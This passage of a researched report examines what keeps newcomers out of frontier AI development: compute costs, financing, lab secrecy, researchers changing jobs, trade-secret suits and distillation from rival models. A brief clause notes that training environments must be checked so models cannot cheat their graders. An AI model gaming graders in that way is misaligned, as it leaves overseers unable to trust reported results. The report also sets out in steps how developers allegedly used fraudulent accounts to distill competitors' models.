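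Other estimates of the up-front cost are somewhat higher. A separate calculation by Epoch AI gives $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, and The Information cites an estimate of up to $50 billion from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang.

However, a developer can rent computing capacity instead of building it. Axios' *How the currency of the AI economy actually works* (2026) explains that when OpenAI or Anthropic signs a deal with a cloud company, it buys reserved chip capacity, networking and storage, and the cloud company takes care of the building. At Epoch AI's price, the capacity that OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have cost about $72 billion to build, more than four times its cloud bill for the year. Smaller developers can also save by renting, since the 10,000 chips that cost $300 million to buy would cost about $43 million to rent for 90 days at $2 per chip per hour. A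 company that wants to train one respectable model therefore doesn't need to own a data centre, and the financial barrier it faces is much lower than the price of building one.

A newcomer that wants as much compute as the leaders have will find renting harder. Even Anthropic couldn't get enough in spring 2026. Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that paying customers were hitting usage limits and outages, and that OpenAI promised to double its own limits when Anthropic capped use at busy times. By May, the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% since the start of the year. That increase would hardly stop a well-funded newcomer, since the leaders triple or quadruple their spending every year. The greater difficulty is probably finding enough available chips and accepting cloud companies' terms.

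Anthropic filed a prospectus in October 2026 for a planned sale of shares to the public. In an amended version, it attributes a third-quarter operating loss of $567 million mainly to two items: a $2 billion charge for matching employees' donations and $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under multi-year contracts. The short-term commitments made up about half of Anthropic's compute spending that quarter. A newcomer without existing contracts would have to pay the higher price for all its compute or sign multi-year contracts.

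Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026), an article on the earlier version of the prospectus, reports that some of the deals run for as long as 20 years. Anthropic owes much of the money whether or not it uses the capacity, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Renting on these terms carries much of the risk of owning. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said there is "no hedge on earth" against buying too much compute, because a company that overestimates demand could go bankrupt.

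Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent compute to Anthropic, invest in it and buy its models, but they also sell competing models. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that these suppliers could put their own needs first. A prospectus lists almost everything that might go wrong, so this warning is weaker evidence than the prices Anthropic paid. The company uses several kinds of chip to depend less on any one supplier, but says the software for this took years of significant investment. It is also planning its own data centres under the name Anthropic Direct, with partners providing the sites and power. In the meantime, it has leased capacity from xAI, another competitor.

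### Can developers borrow the money?

Lenders can supply most of this money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) examined how they financed Anthropic's plan, announced in November 2025, to invest $50 billion in American infrastructure. Anthropic's annualised revenue was then below $9 billion. By August 2026, lenders had committed nearly that $50 billion: $34.5 billion for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPU chips, and about $15.2 billion for five data centres.

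The chip deal works in four steps:

1. Investors lend money to a separate company created for the deal.
2. That company buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years.
3. Anthropic's lease payments cover the interest and repay the debt.
4. If Anthropic stops paying, the company's lenders have a claim on the chips, and Broadcom, which profits from sales of TPUs, covers losses on most of the debt up to a limit.

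Broadcom guarantees $30 billion of the debt. Of this, $24 billion carries an interest rate of 5.75%, while the $4.5 billion without a guarantee carries 8.5%. On $24 billion, the difference of 2.75 percentage points would come to $660 million a year. Part of that difference arises because investors in the guaranteed debt are also repaid first. Google similarly supports the data centres by guaranteeing some of the rent that Fluidstack, a cloud company, owes their owners.

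Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of frontier compute, which is convincing for Anthropic. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling about 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56–63 billion before fees. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, so it had used very little of its investors' money.

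The case study is much less reassuring for a newcomer. Investors lent only 13% of the money for the chips without a guarantee, and even that went to a company with billions in revenue. Broadcom and Google had a commercial reason to support Anthropic because it was about to use an enormous number of TPUs. A company with no customers would have to persuade a supplier that it, too, would become a large buyer.

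In its introduction to a discussion with executives from three specialised cloud companies, The Information described capital as a bigger constraint than compute. Those companies are much smaller than Google and don't have its credit. Even the largest data centre owners are reaching the limits of what they can pay from their own income. In June, Epoch AI projected that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

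### Last year's frontier and today's

The frontier gets more expensive every year, even though any given level of capability gets cheaper. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models running on a personal computer could do what only the best models had been able to do less than a year earlier, so a developer can't rely on one good model for long. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, which means it more than triples each year.

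Suppose a leading model cost $100 million to train a year ago. At Cottier and colleagues' growth rate, a leading model now costs $240 million. Chips now provide about 1.4 times as much computation per dollar as they did a year ago. If better algorithms have also cut the compute needed to a third, roughly the rate Aschenbrenner estimated, a developer can reproduce last year's model for about $24 million, a tenth of the cost of matching today's leader. A developer that knew none of the new algorithms would spend about $72 million to reproduce last year's model and $720 million to match today's.

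The same assumptions show how quickly a company would fall behind if it started level with the leader and then stopped raising its spending, stopped learning new techniques, or both:

| Follower's spending | Learns every new technique at once | Learns no new techniques |
|---|---|---|
| Grows as fast as the leader's | Keeps up | Falls 5.7 months further behind each year |
| Stays the same | Falls 4.6 months further behind each year | Falls 10.3 months further behind each year |

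On these figures, missing out on the techniques is slightly worse than missing out on the money. If the leader's spending quadruples every year, as Anthropic's compute spending has, missing out on the money becomes worse. A follower that holds its spending steady then loses 5.9 months a year, while one that learns nothing new loses 4.7. Few companies learn nothing for a whole year, because researchers change jobs and some developers publish their methods. Many more hold their spending steady while the leader's grows several times over, because most companies cannot afford that growth.

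## What do the leading developers keep secret, and would knowing it help an entrant?

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in 2020, it published the model's size, the mix of training data and the training settings. It disclosed far less about GPT-4. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the model as a Transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using people's ratings of its answers. OpenAI gave no further details of the model's size, hardware, training compute, dataset or training method, citing competition and the safety implications of such large models.

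OpenAI did publish one technical result that competitors could use. Its researchers predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from much smaller models trained in the same way. They fitted the curve

L(C) = aC^b + c

where L is the loss, C is training compute, and a, b and c are constants. Some of the small models used 10,000 times less compute than GPT-4, yet the prediction was very accurate. However, OpenAI didn't give the constants, and it drew the chart with GPT-4's compute set to 1, so readers could see the shape of the curve but not how much compute GPT-4 had used. Competitors learned that small experiments could predict the result of a very large run, but not which methods made the results so predictable.

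### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Other developers have also become less open, according to an index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scores 13 companies on 100 indicators, each a yes-or-no question about whether a company discloses something. Of these, 34 concern the resources used to build a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 its use after release.

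The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 40 in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), a summary by the index's own team, lists especially large falls for Meta, from 60 to 31, and Mistral, from 55 to 18.

These figures probably overstate the decline because the test changed. In 2025, 55 of the indicators were new and only nine were unchanged. Wan and colleagues also made several of the revised indicators stricter. The four companies that joined the index all scored in the bottom half. In 2024 every company had submitted a report on itself, often with information it had never published. In 2025 only seven did so, and the researchers had to search for public information about the other six, including Mistral and Anthropic. Meta did submit a report, but its score fell because it had released its Llama 4 model without a technical report.

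Some companies became more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it had used 6 × 10²³ operations to train its model, but gave no such figure in 2025.

Leading developers are especially secretive about what goes into a model. The table shows the percentage of available points that seven of them earned in four categories.

| Developer | How it acquired data | Size and make-up of data | Compute | Model information |
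|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% | 75% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% | 75% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% | 75% |
| Average of all 13 companies | 31% | 15% | 26% | 38% |

Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba revealed a lot about their models by releasing the weights, which show the size and design. They disclosed much less about their data. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) covers 16 notable open releases, none of which came with a full data recipe.

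IBM scored 95 out of 100, the highest score in the index's history. IBM and Writer, which sells AI to businesses, were the only companies to disclose the compute for their final training runs. Both spent about $10 million or less on the models they described, so a newcomer can learn little from their disclosures about how to train a frontier model.

### Model size and training compute

*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that no developer of a leading model has published its training compute. Epoch AI tries to estimate it from outside, but about half of the 1,102 notable models in its database have no figure, according to Our World in Data, a publisher of research and statistics. The highest estimate, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. If H100 chips ran at a third of their top 8-bit speed and cost $2 an hour each to rent, that much computation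 would cost about $790 million.

Such estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more (Bachler, 2026, *AI leaders say they want transparency*). With an error that large, the cost could be anywhere from $26 million to $24 billion. A competitor that knew the exact figure would know how much to budget but would still have to pay for the chips.

Knowing the size of a leading developer's model would probably save a newcomer little. The newcomer can look at the size of open-weight models that rank near the top, such as Kimi, and test its own design on a small scale. Ten test runs that each use a thousandth of the final run's compute add 1% to its cost. Developing a method that gives reliable results at both scales costs more.

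The relationship between a model's size and the amount of its training data is more useful to know than either figure alone. For a given amount of compute, a developer can train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more. In 2022 Google's DeepMind showed that many developers had been making their models too large. Its Chinchilla model, with 70 billion parameters, outperformed a DeepMind model four times its size that used a similar amount of compute but about a fifth as much text.

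According to Buck's *How useful is the information you get*, a post for the AI safety group Redwood Research, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic knew about these scaling laws before DeepMind published them. Until then, a company outside this group could have wasted a large part of its budget on a model that was the wrong size for its training data, but the finding has given nobody an advantage since publication.

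### Data

A data recipe lists the sources a developer used, the proportion of each, and how it removed poor material. A newcomer with the recipe could skip many experiments, but it would still have to collect and process the data. IBM put the cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing, twice as much as for the final pretraining run.

A newcomer can't obtain some of the training data at all. Developers may train on conversations from their own products, pay people to write new examples, or license text from publishers. Knowing about a competitor's licence doesn't give a newcomer the right to use the text, although it may show which publishers are willing to sell. The recipe would therefore save a newcomer a moderate amount, and more if it already had a large collection of text.

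Buck doubts that secret data mixes matter much, but the post is about what would help safety researchers, who have less use for such details than a company building a model does.

### Training methods and failed experiments

Reinforcement learning is the stage in which a grader scores a model's attempts. Developers need a training method for it and a large supply of environments, which are tasks with a grader attached. A coding environment might contain a faulty program and tests that the corrected version has to pass.

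A valuable method can be hard to keep secret for long. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason at length before answering. Buck estimates that OpenAI kept this work secret for ten months before releasing the model in September 2024. After that, competitors at least knew that the approach worked. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) for the research organisation RAND, gives the concept of a reasoning model as an example of an insight that outsiders can easily notice and reverse-engineer.

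Training environments probably protect a lead for longer than the basic method does. A newcomer that learned which kinds of task a leader used would still have to create thousands of such tasks and check that models couldn't cheat the graders. If it obtained the environments themselves, it could start training on them at once.

Records of failed experiments may save a newcomer the most money, since experiments and other research took up most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024. Some of that work only ruled ideas out. Someone who studies the finished model can find traces of the techniques that worked, but few of the ideas OpenAI tried and abandoned.

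According to Buck, OpenAI's researchers learned well before outsiders that scaling up reinforcement learning on long, multi-step tasks would not be enough for massive gains in capability. A company that didn't know about this negative result could spend heavily on the same idea. However, a technique that fails in one model may work in a larger or differently designed one, so a competitor can't rely completely on another company's negative results.

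Disclosures by IBM and Writer suggest that much of this cost is specific to the frontier. IBM spent $2 million of its $10 million finding good training settings and another $2 million on post-training, including experiments. Writer spent about $1.5 million of its $7–8 million on research. Copying either company's methods perfectly would therefore save at most 20–40% of the total cost, whereas knowing everything OpenAI learned in 2024 could save up to 90% of its research compute. This is probably because smaller developers can build on published work, while the leaders spend most of their money testing unpublished ideas.

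### Hidden reasoning and restricted models

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. When OpenAI released o1, it showed users only a summary of these steps and gave competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A competitor could use the full text to train its own model, which is a form of distillation. The full text may be more useful than a description of OpenAI's method because each worked solution is a ready-made training example, but the competitor would still need a capable model to train.

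Developers can also withhold the model itself. In April 2026 Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. Anthropic said the model was too good at hacking for general release. The restriction also prevented most competitors from training on the model's answers or studying how it worked.

Anthropic did not keep the model's abilities secret. It published test results about a month after its staff started using the model. In June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Competitors therefore went without access to this class of model for only a few months.

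Delays have sometimes been longer. OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. Buck thinks competition now forces companies to release models faster, but a company with a secure lead could wait.

### Information for the public and recipes for rivals

Much of what the public wants to know would do little to help a competitor. Bachler argues that people need figures for training compute to judge how quickly AI could advance. If progress comes mainly from more compute, shortages of chips and electricity could slow it, but if it comes mainly from better methods, it could continue despite those shortages. Ritchie points out that some regulators already receive the compute figures, so developers could publish them without collecting new data.

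Anthropic has begun to publish some information of this kind. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI systems carry out, how well the company oversees them, and how it allocates compute. Competitors might infer from the allocation figures where Anthropic expects progress, but none of this would show them the techniques for training a model.

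The boundary between what developers keep secret and what they disclose is harder to draw when outsiders need technical evidence to check a developer's claims. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied Anthropic's internal data for about 11 weeks and interviewed employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

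METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) contains the main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers." METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and whether they affected its findings. METR also saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report, according to its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026).

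The cuts are evidence that Anthropic believes its internal results would help competitors. They are weaker evidence of how much the results would help, because Anthropic loses little by removing too much. The arrangement also shows that a developer can let outsiders check its claims without giving its methods to rivals.

### Other reasons for secrecy

Developers also keep secrets to reduce their legal risk, not just to keep competitors out. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright suits discourage companies from describing their training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. A company that lists its sources could give future plaintiffs evidence. If it publishes what it knows about a model's risks, that could also help customers sue if the model harms them.

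Preventing misuse is a more convincing reason to restrict a model that is good at hacking than to hide how many chips OpenAI used for GPT-4. Restricting the model makes it harder for criminals to use, while hiding the number of chips would help prevent harm mainly by making it harder for others to build a similar model.

Some companies may not think disclosure is worth the effort. Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to submit reports. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't consider itself an AI developer. IBM earned every available point for disclosing the resources behind its model, so full disclosure of those resources is possible, at least for a company that isn't competing at the frontier.

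Secrecy alone is therefore poor evidence that lacking a piece of information keeps newcomers out. This is especially true of training data, because copyright concerns would give a developer reason to hide it even without competitors.

### How much are the secrets worth?

Buck argues that AI companies have few private techniques that set their models apart. Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the leaders had many important secrets, the gap should be larger. Buck estimates that access to one company's private information would be about as useful as seeing everything outsiders will know 2.5 months from now. AI company staff gave Buck similar answers.

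The estimate is a guess about information useful for AI safety, and it may be too low for a newcomer that wants to build a model. Buck regularly talks to AI company employees and hears industry rumours, so a company without such contacts would have more to learn. Buck also acknowledges that many open-weight developers have probably trained on the outputs of closed models. These developers' algorithms may therefore be further behind than their test results suggest.

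Brass-Gershovich and colleagues start from nearly the opposite premise, warning that leaks could wipe out advantages that took years and billions of dollars to build. A better training method can help a competitor more than a copied model because it can improve every model the competitor builds afterwards. For example, a competitor that had learned how to train models on people's ratings before anyone published the technique could have made all its later models more useful.

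Their report is about how to protect such knowledge and doesn't try to measure how much harm a particular theft would do. They accept that some insights give an advantage for only a few weeks, while others may remain valuable for years.

The two views are compatible if a company can spend years finding a technique that others then learn or rediscover within a few months. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite research showing that better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a newcomer that learns every improvement 2.5 months late needs about 1.24 times as much compute as a developer that knows all the latest methods, and one that is two years behind needs 8 times as much. If a model costs that developer $100 million in compute, the first newcomer would pay about $124 million and the second $800 million.

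Even the lower price of $100 million is more than most companies could spend on a single model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues similarly argue that stolen training recipes are valuable only to someone with enough compute, data and engineering talent to use them. The leaders' secrets would therefore be worth most to large technology companies and well-funded developers that are already close to the frontier.

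## How quickly do the secrets get out?

In other industries, competitors have usually learned a company's secrets within a year or two. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American companies for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). Competitors typically knew about a decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months, and knew in detail how a new one worked within about a year. The information spread through suppliers, customers, employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, and the study of finished products.

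AI developers' secrets can get out in the same ways. A competitor can also train a model on the answers from a leading developer's model, and so reproduce some of its abilities without learning how it was built.

### Ideas are harder to guard than weights

Algorithmic insights, meaning techniques or design knowledge that improve models or make them cheaper to train, are rarely in one place, whereas a developer can keep a model's weights on a few well-protected servers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that the same training method can exist in code, in internal documents and in the memories of the people who developed it. Many employees may need the method to do their jobs, and any of them could pass it on.

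Small ideas are the hardest to protect. Few people could memorise a training system with tens of thousands of lines of code, but a researcher can explain a useful trick in a few sentences. Some of the most valuable ideas are also small. At a workshop held by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, experts thought an idea like the attention mechanism, which is central to the Transformer, could leak through an overheard phone call.

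The study lists 44 ways an insight could leak. The experts thought that leaks through people, including careless ones, were highly feasible even for the least capable attackers. A developer can reduce the risk by dividing up its work so that few employees know a whole method. The basic precautions cost little, but the strictest include isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel and communication, which would probably slow the research. The record of leaks that have actually happened is patchier.

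### Researchers who change jobs

Top researchers often move between the leading developers. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* gives several examples from summer 2026. Noam Shazeer left Google for OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper left Google for Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines Lab within a year, reportedly to return to OpenAI. Meta had spent heavily on recruiting researchers since 2025, but several of them soon left, some for OpenAI.

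California's ban on noncompete agreements makes these moves easy. Since 2024 the ban has also covered agreements that employees signed in other states. Some employers elsewhere can make researchers wait before joining a competitor. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had noncompete agreements of up to a year with some of its British staff. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, much of what a researcher knows will be out of date after a year's wait.

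Job changes probably spread secrets faster among the leaders than to newcomers. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000–200,000 at DeepSeek. Some researchers move to poorer companies, for instance from OpenAI to Mistral, but those companies also lose people to the leaders.

### What trade-secret law protects

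A California employer can't stop an engineer from joining a competitor, but it can sue over secrets the engineer takes along. Federal law protects information that is valuable because others don't know it, as long as the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that employees who left for OpenAI had taken confidential information, including source code. A federal judge dismissed one version of the suit in February 2026 and ended the case in June, according to South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). By then it had narrowed to a single recruiting presentation, in which a former xAI engineer had allegedly revealed techniques for training Grok 4.

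In *The New York Times Features Sarah Tishler's Analysis of Legal Gray Areas*, from the law firm Beck Reed Riden, the trade-secret lawyer Sarah Tishler gives two reasons why xAI's suit against OpenAI failed. xAI offered too little to suggest that OpenAI's staff knew they were hearing trade secrets, and the judge held that a company doesn't break the law just by hearing a secret that a job candidate volunteers. In July OpenAI asked the court to make xAI pay about $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees.

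Apple sued OpenAI the same month, alleging that an engineer downloaded dozens of confidential files after leaving Apple and that an OpenAI executive told job candidates to bring Apple parts to interviews. In August Apple said that at least 11 more former employees might have kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. By October OpenAI had claimed that one of its former employees gave Apple files about an unreleased AI product, according to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*. Apple's allegations mostly concern hardware, so they reveal little about how training methods spread.

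The law protects a company's files better than it protects what its employees remember. In 2020 Apple won a California case on the principle that a company may hire people who know a competitor's business, unless it does something else wrong. A developer can therefore legally acquire a competitor's tacit know-how by hiring its staff. The dismissal of xAI's case is poor evidence that nothing leaked, because xAI would have lost even if the engineer had revealed the company's secrets.

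### Rediscovering a method

Competitors can sometimes work out a method without any leak. In January 2025, four months after OpenAI released o1, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper on how it was trained. Several other developers followed within months. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the approach about two weeks after OpenAI announced it.

Some followers used much less computing power than OpenAI. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained R1 with 4 × 10²⁴ operations and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

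Knowing that something is possible helps a competitor decide to invest in it. When DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built RoseTTAFold, which used perhaps half as much compute and scored about 80% on a test where AlphaFold 2 scored 90%.

If OpenAI kept its reasoning research secret for ten months before releasing o1, as Buck estimates, the method stayed private for about 14 months in total. Mansfield found that development decisions stayed secret for 12 to 18 months, and this case falls within that range. Most of the 14 months came before the release, so a developer that has to release models quickly will lose such secrets sooner.

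R1 may not be purely a rediscovery, since OpenAI alleges that DeepSeek trained it partly on ChatGPT's answers. Rediscovery also takes time and money. Even a company that understood a new method on the day of its release would need to train a model with it, which might take three months. MiniMax and Zhipu spend most of their research compute on work other than final training runs, so they evidently can't learn everything they need from the leaders.

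### An accidental leak

In 2026 Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, its tool for programmers. Claude Code passes a programmer's request to the model, lets the model read files and run commands, and sends back the results. This kind of software is called a harness, and a good one can make the same model much more useful.

The leaked code let competitors study how Anthropic instructs the model and manages long tasks, but it didn't include the model's weights or training methods, and OpenAI already had a competing tool. It is unclear whether anyone gained much. Anthropic still ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index in September, so the leak did no obvious damage to its position, although its competitors might have been further behind without it.

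### How distillation works

Distillation is training one model, called the student, on the outputs of another, called the teacher. When the teacher belongs to another company, the process usually has five steps:

1. The developer writes many prompts that cover the skills it wants, such as fixing errors in code.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the answers.
3. It removes bad answers, for example by running the code to see whether it works.
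4. It trains the student to predict each answer one token at a time, just as a model learns from ordinary text.
5. It often continues with reinforcement learning on new tasks.

In the original form of distillation, the student also learns how likely the teacher thought every other possible token was. At each point in the text, training reduces

loss = −Σ p(v) log q(v)

where p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v, q(v) is the student's, and the sum covers every possible token. A customer who sees only the finished text doesn't have these probabilities. The loss is then −log q(v) for the one token that the teacher chose, so each example contains less information.

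*Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes how developers can also use a stronger teacher model to remove errors from training data or to grade the student's attempts during reinforcement learning. None of this reveals how the teacher's developer trained it, so a company can copy much of what a model does without learning the methods it would need to build a better one.

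Distillation is a normal technique when a developer uses its own models or has permission to use another's. Frontier developers use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their best models. The dispute is about companies that train on the outputs of a competitor's model in violation of the competitor's terms of service.

### The allegations against Chinese developers

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China.

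| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main skills it allegedly targeted |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Using tools, coding, data analysis, vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding, using tools |

Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from technical records. It also said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. None of the three companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the allegations.

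In June Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses from Claude (Ofonagoro, 2026, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). In July Michael Kratsios, a technology official in the Trump administration, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that researchers saw no evidence for such claims and that some credited Kimi K3's own technical innovations.

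EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* describes an advisory that American agencies issued on 8 September. China's Ministry of Commerce called the allegations groundless and said that developers everywhere, including American ones, use distillation (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). At the end of September, OpenAI also accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

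The ministry has a point about American companies. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, testified in a 2026 trial that xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

Anthropic is a better source on how many requests it received than on what the Chinese companies did with the answers, because it can't see their training runs. It also has a stake in the argument, since it supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and argues that distillation makes those restrictions look less effective than they are.

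### Is distillation illegal?

No American court has clearly decided whether training on a competitor's outputs without permission breaks trade-secret law. The law allows reverse engineering, so a company may buy a product and study how it works. A customer who questions a model through an API arguably does the same. But OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service forbid using the answers to build a competing model, and Tishler, of the law firm Beck Reed Riden, considers it an open question whether breaking those terms would make the method improper.

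The closest precedent may be *Compulife v. Newman* (2020), a case about insurance prices. The defendants used a program to collect more than 43 million quotes from a public website in four days. A federal appeals court held that this could be improper even though anyone could look up a single quote. A developer could argue that collecting millions of answers from its model is improper for the same reason.

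Copyright law may not help, because distillation copies a model's behaviour rather than particular text. An American court would find it difficult to enforce even a clear ban against companies in China. Developers probably rely more on detecting and blocking suspicious accounts than on going to court.

### How much catching up does distillation explain?

Nobody has directly measured the effect of distilled data on Chinese models. According to CNAS, that would require training the same model twice, with and without the data, at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. Outsiders also lack the model and the data.

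CNAS argues indirectly that distillation has a large effect. It reasons that Chinese developers are skilled and face fierce competition at home, so they would be unlikely to put so much effort into distillation if it didn't work. That is a good reason to think distillation is useful, but it doesn't show how large the effect is.

CNAS also cites an estimate that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. It compares this with the 6.4 billion tokens of worked examples used to train DeepSeek's R1 and concludes that, even split three ways, the total was orders of magnitude larger. An equal split would give each company about 8 to 21 times R1's dataset, but the companies' shares were far from equal. If every exchange contained the same number of tokens, DeepSeek would have collected only about 1.4 to 3.8 billion tokens, less than R1's dataset,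 while MiniMax would have collected more than 120 billion. The figures are therefore much stronger evidence that distillation helped MiniMax than that it helped DeepSeek.

Experiments with open-weight models give some idea of how much compute distillation can save. Epoch AI studied smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen series that DeepSeek had trained using R1. Without distillation, a model would have needed several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on a test of hard science questions, and hundreds of times as much or more to match them on a maths test. These are narrow tests, and the distilled models still fell short of R1 on the science test, where R1 scored 71.5%. A distilled model with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%.

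Across a broader range of skills, Epoch AI's rough guess is that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage in compute severalfold but doesn't eliminate it. Distillation alone can't put a follower ahead, because the follower has to wait until it can use the leader's model and then train its own, while the leader is already working on the next one.

### What a secret is worth

If better algorithms cut the compute needed about threefold each year, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate, a six-month lead in algorithms reduces it by a factor of about 1.7 and a one-year lead by a factor of 3. An 18-month lead, Mansfield's upper figure, would reduce it by a factor of 5.2.

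Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. If the leaders' secrets lasted about as long, they were as useful as having about 1.9 times as much compute. That estimate is probably too high, because developers publish some of their techniques. If private techniques account for half of the yearly gain, and that half is a factor of about 1.7, keeping all of them secret for six months is as useful as having 1.3 times as much compute, and keeping a single one secret is less useful.

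The table shows how long a developer would have to keep every new technique secret to gain as much as it does from having more compute. The first two rows compare the chips available at the end of 2025, and the last two compare spending on compute in 2025. The figures for Zhipu and MiniMax assume that each company spent at a constant rate all year.

| Comparison | Difference in compute | Secrecy worth the same |
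|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Anthropic | 1.5 times | 4 months |
| OpenAI and xAI | 2.8 times | 11 months |
| Anthropic and Zhipu | about 18 times | 2 years 7 months |
| Anthropic and MiniMax | about 28 times | 3 years |

Between OpenAI and Anthropic, a few months of secrecy can matter as much as the difference in compute. For a company the size of Zhipu, compute matters far more, and the leaders' secrets would have to last much longer than the method behind o1 did to matter as much. Even if distillation made Zhipu's compute go four times as far, Zhipu would still be at a disadvantage of about 4.4 times, the same as 16 months of perfect secrecy would create.

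Leaks also help large developers more than small ones when a technique works best at scale. The Transformer, for example, saves proportionally more compute in larger training runs. A company with few chips could learn such a technique on the same day as OpenAI and still gain less from it.

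## How much of the performance difference does compute explain?

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, estimated how much compute and developers' own techniques each contribute to performance, using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They concluded that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier, and that developers' techniques matter more for small, cheap models.

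### The regression

Most of the models come from a leaderboard on Hugging Face, a site where developers post open-weight models. Mertens and colleagues added closed models from other sources and looked up the amount of training data by hand. They measured performance with MMLU-Pro, a difficult multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected the scores for lucky guesses. Then they fitted this equation:

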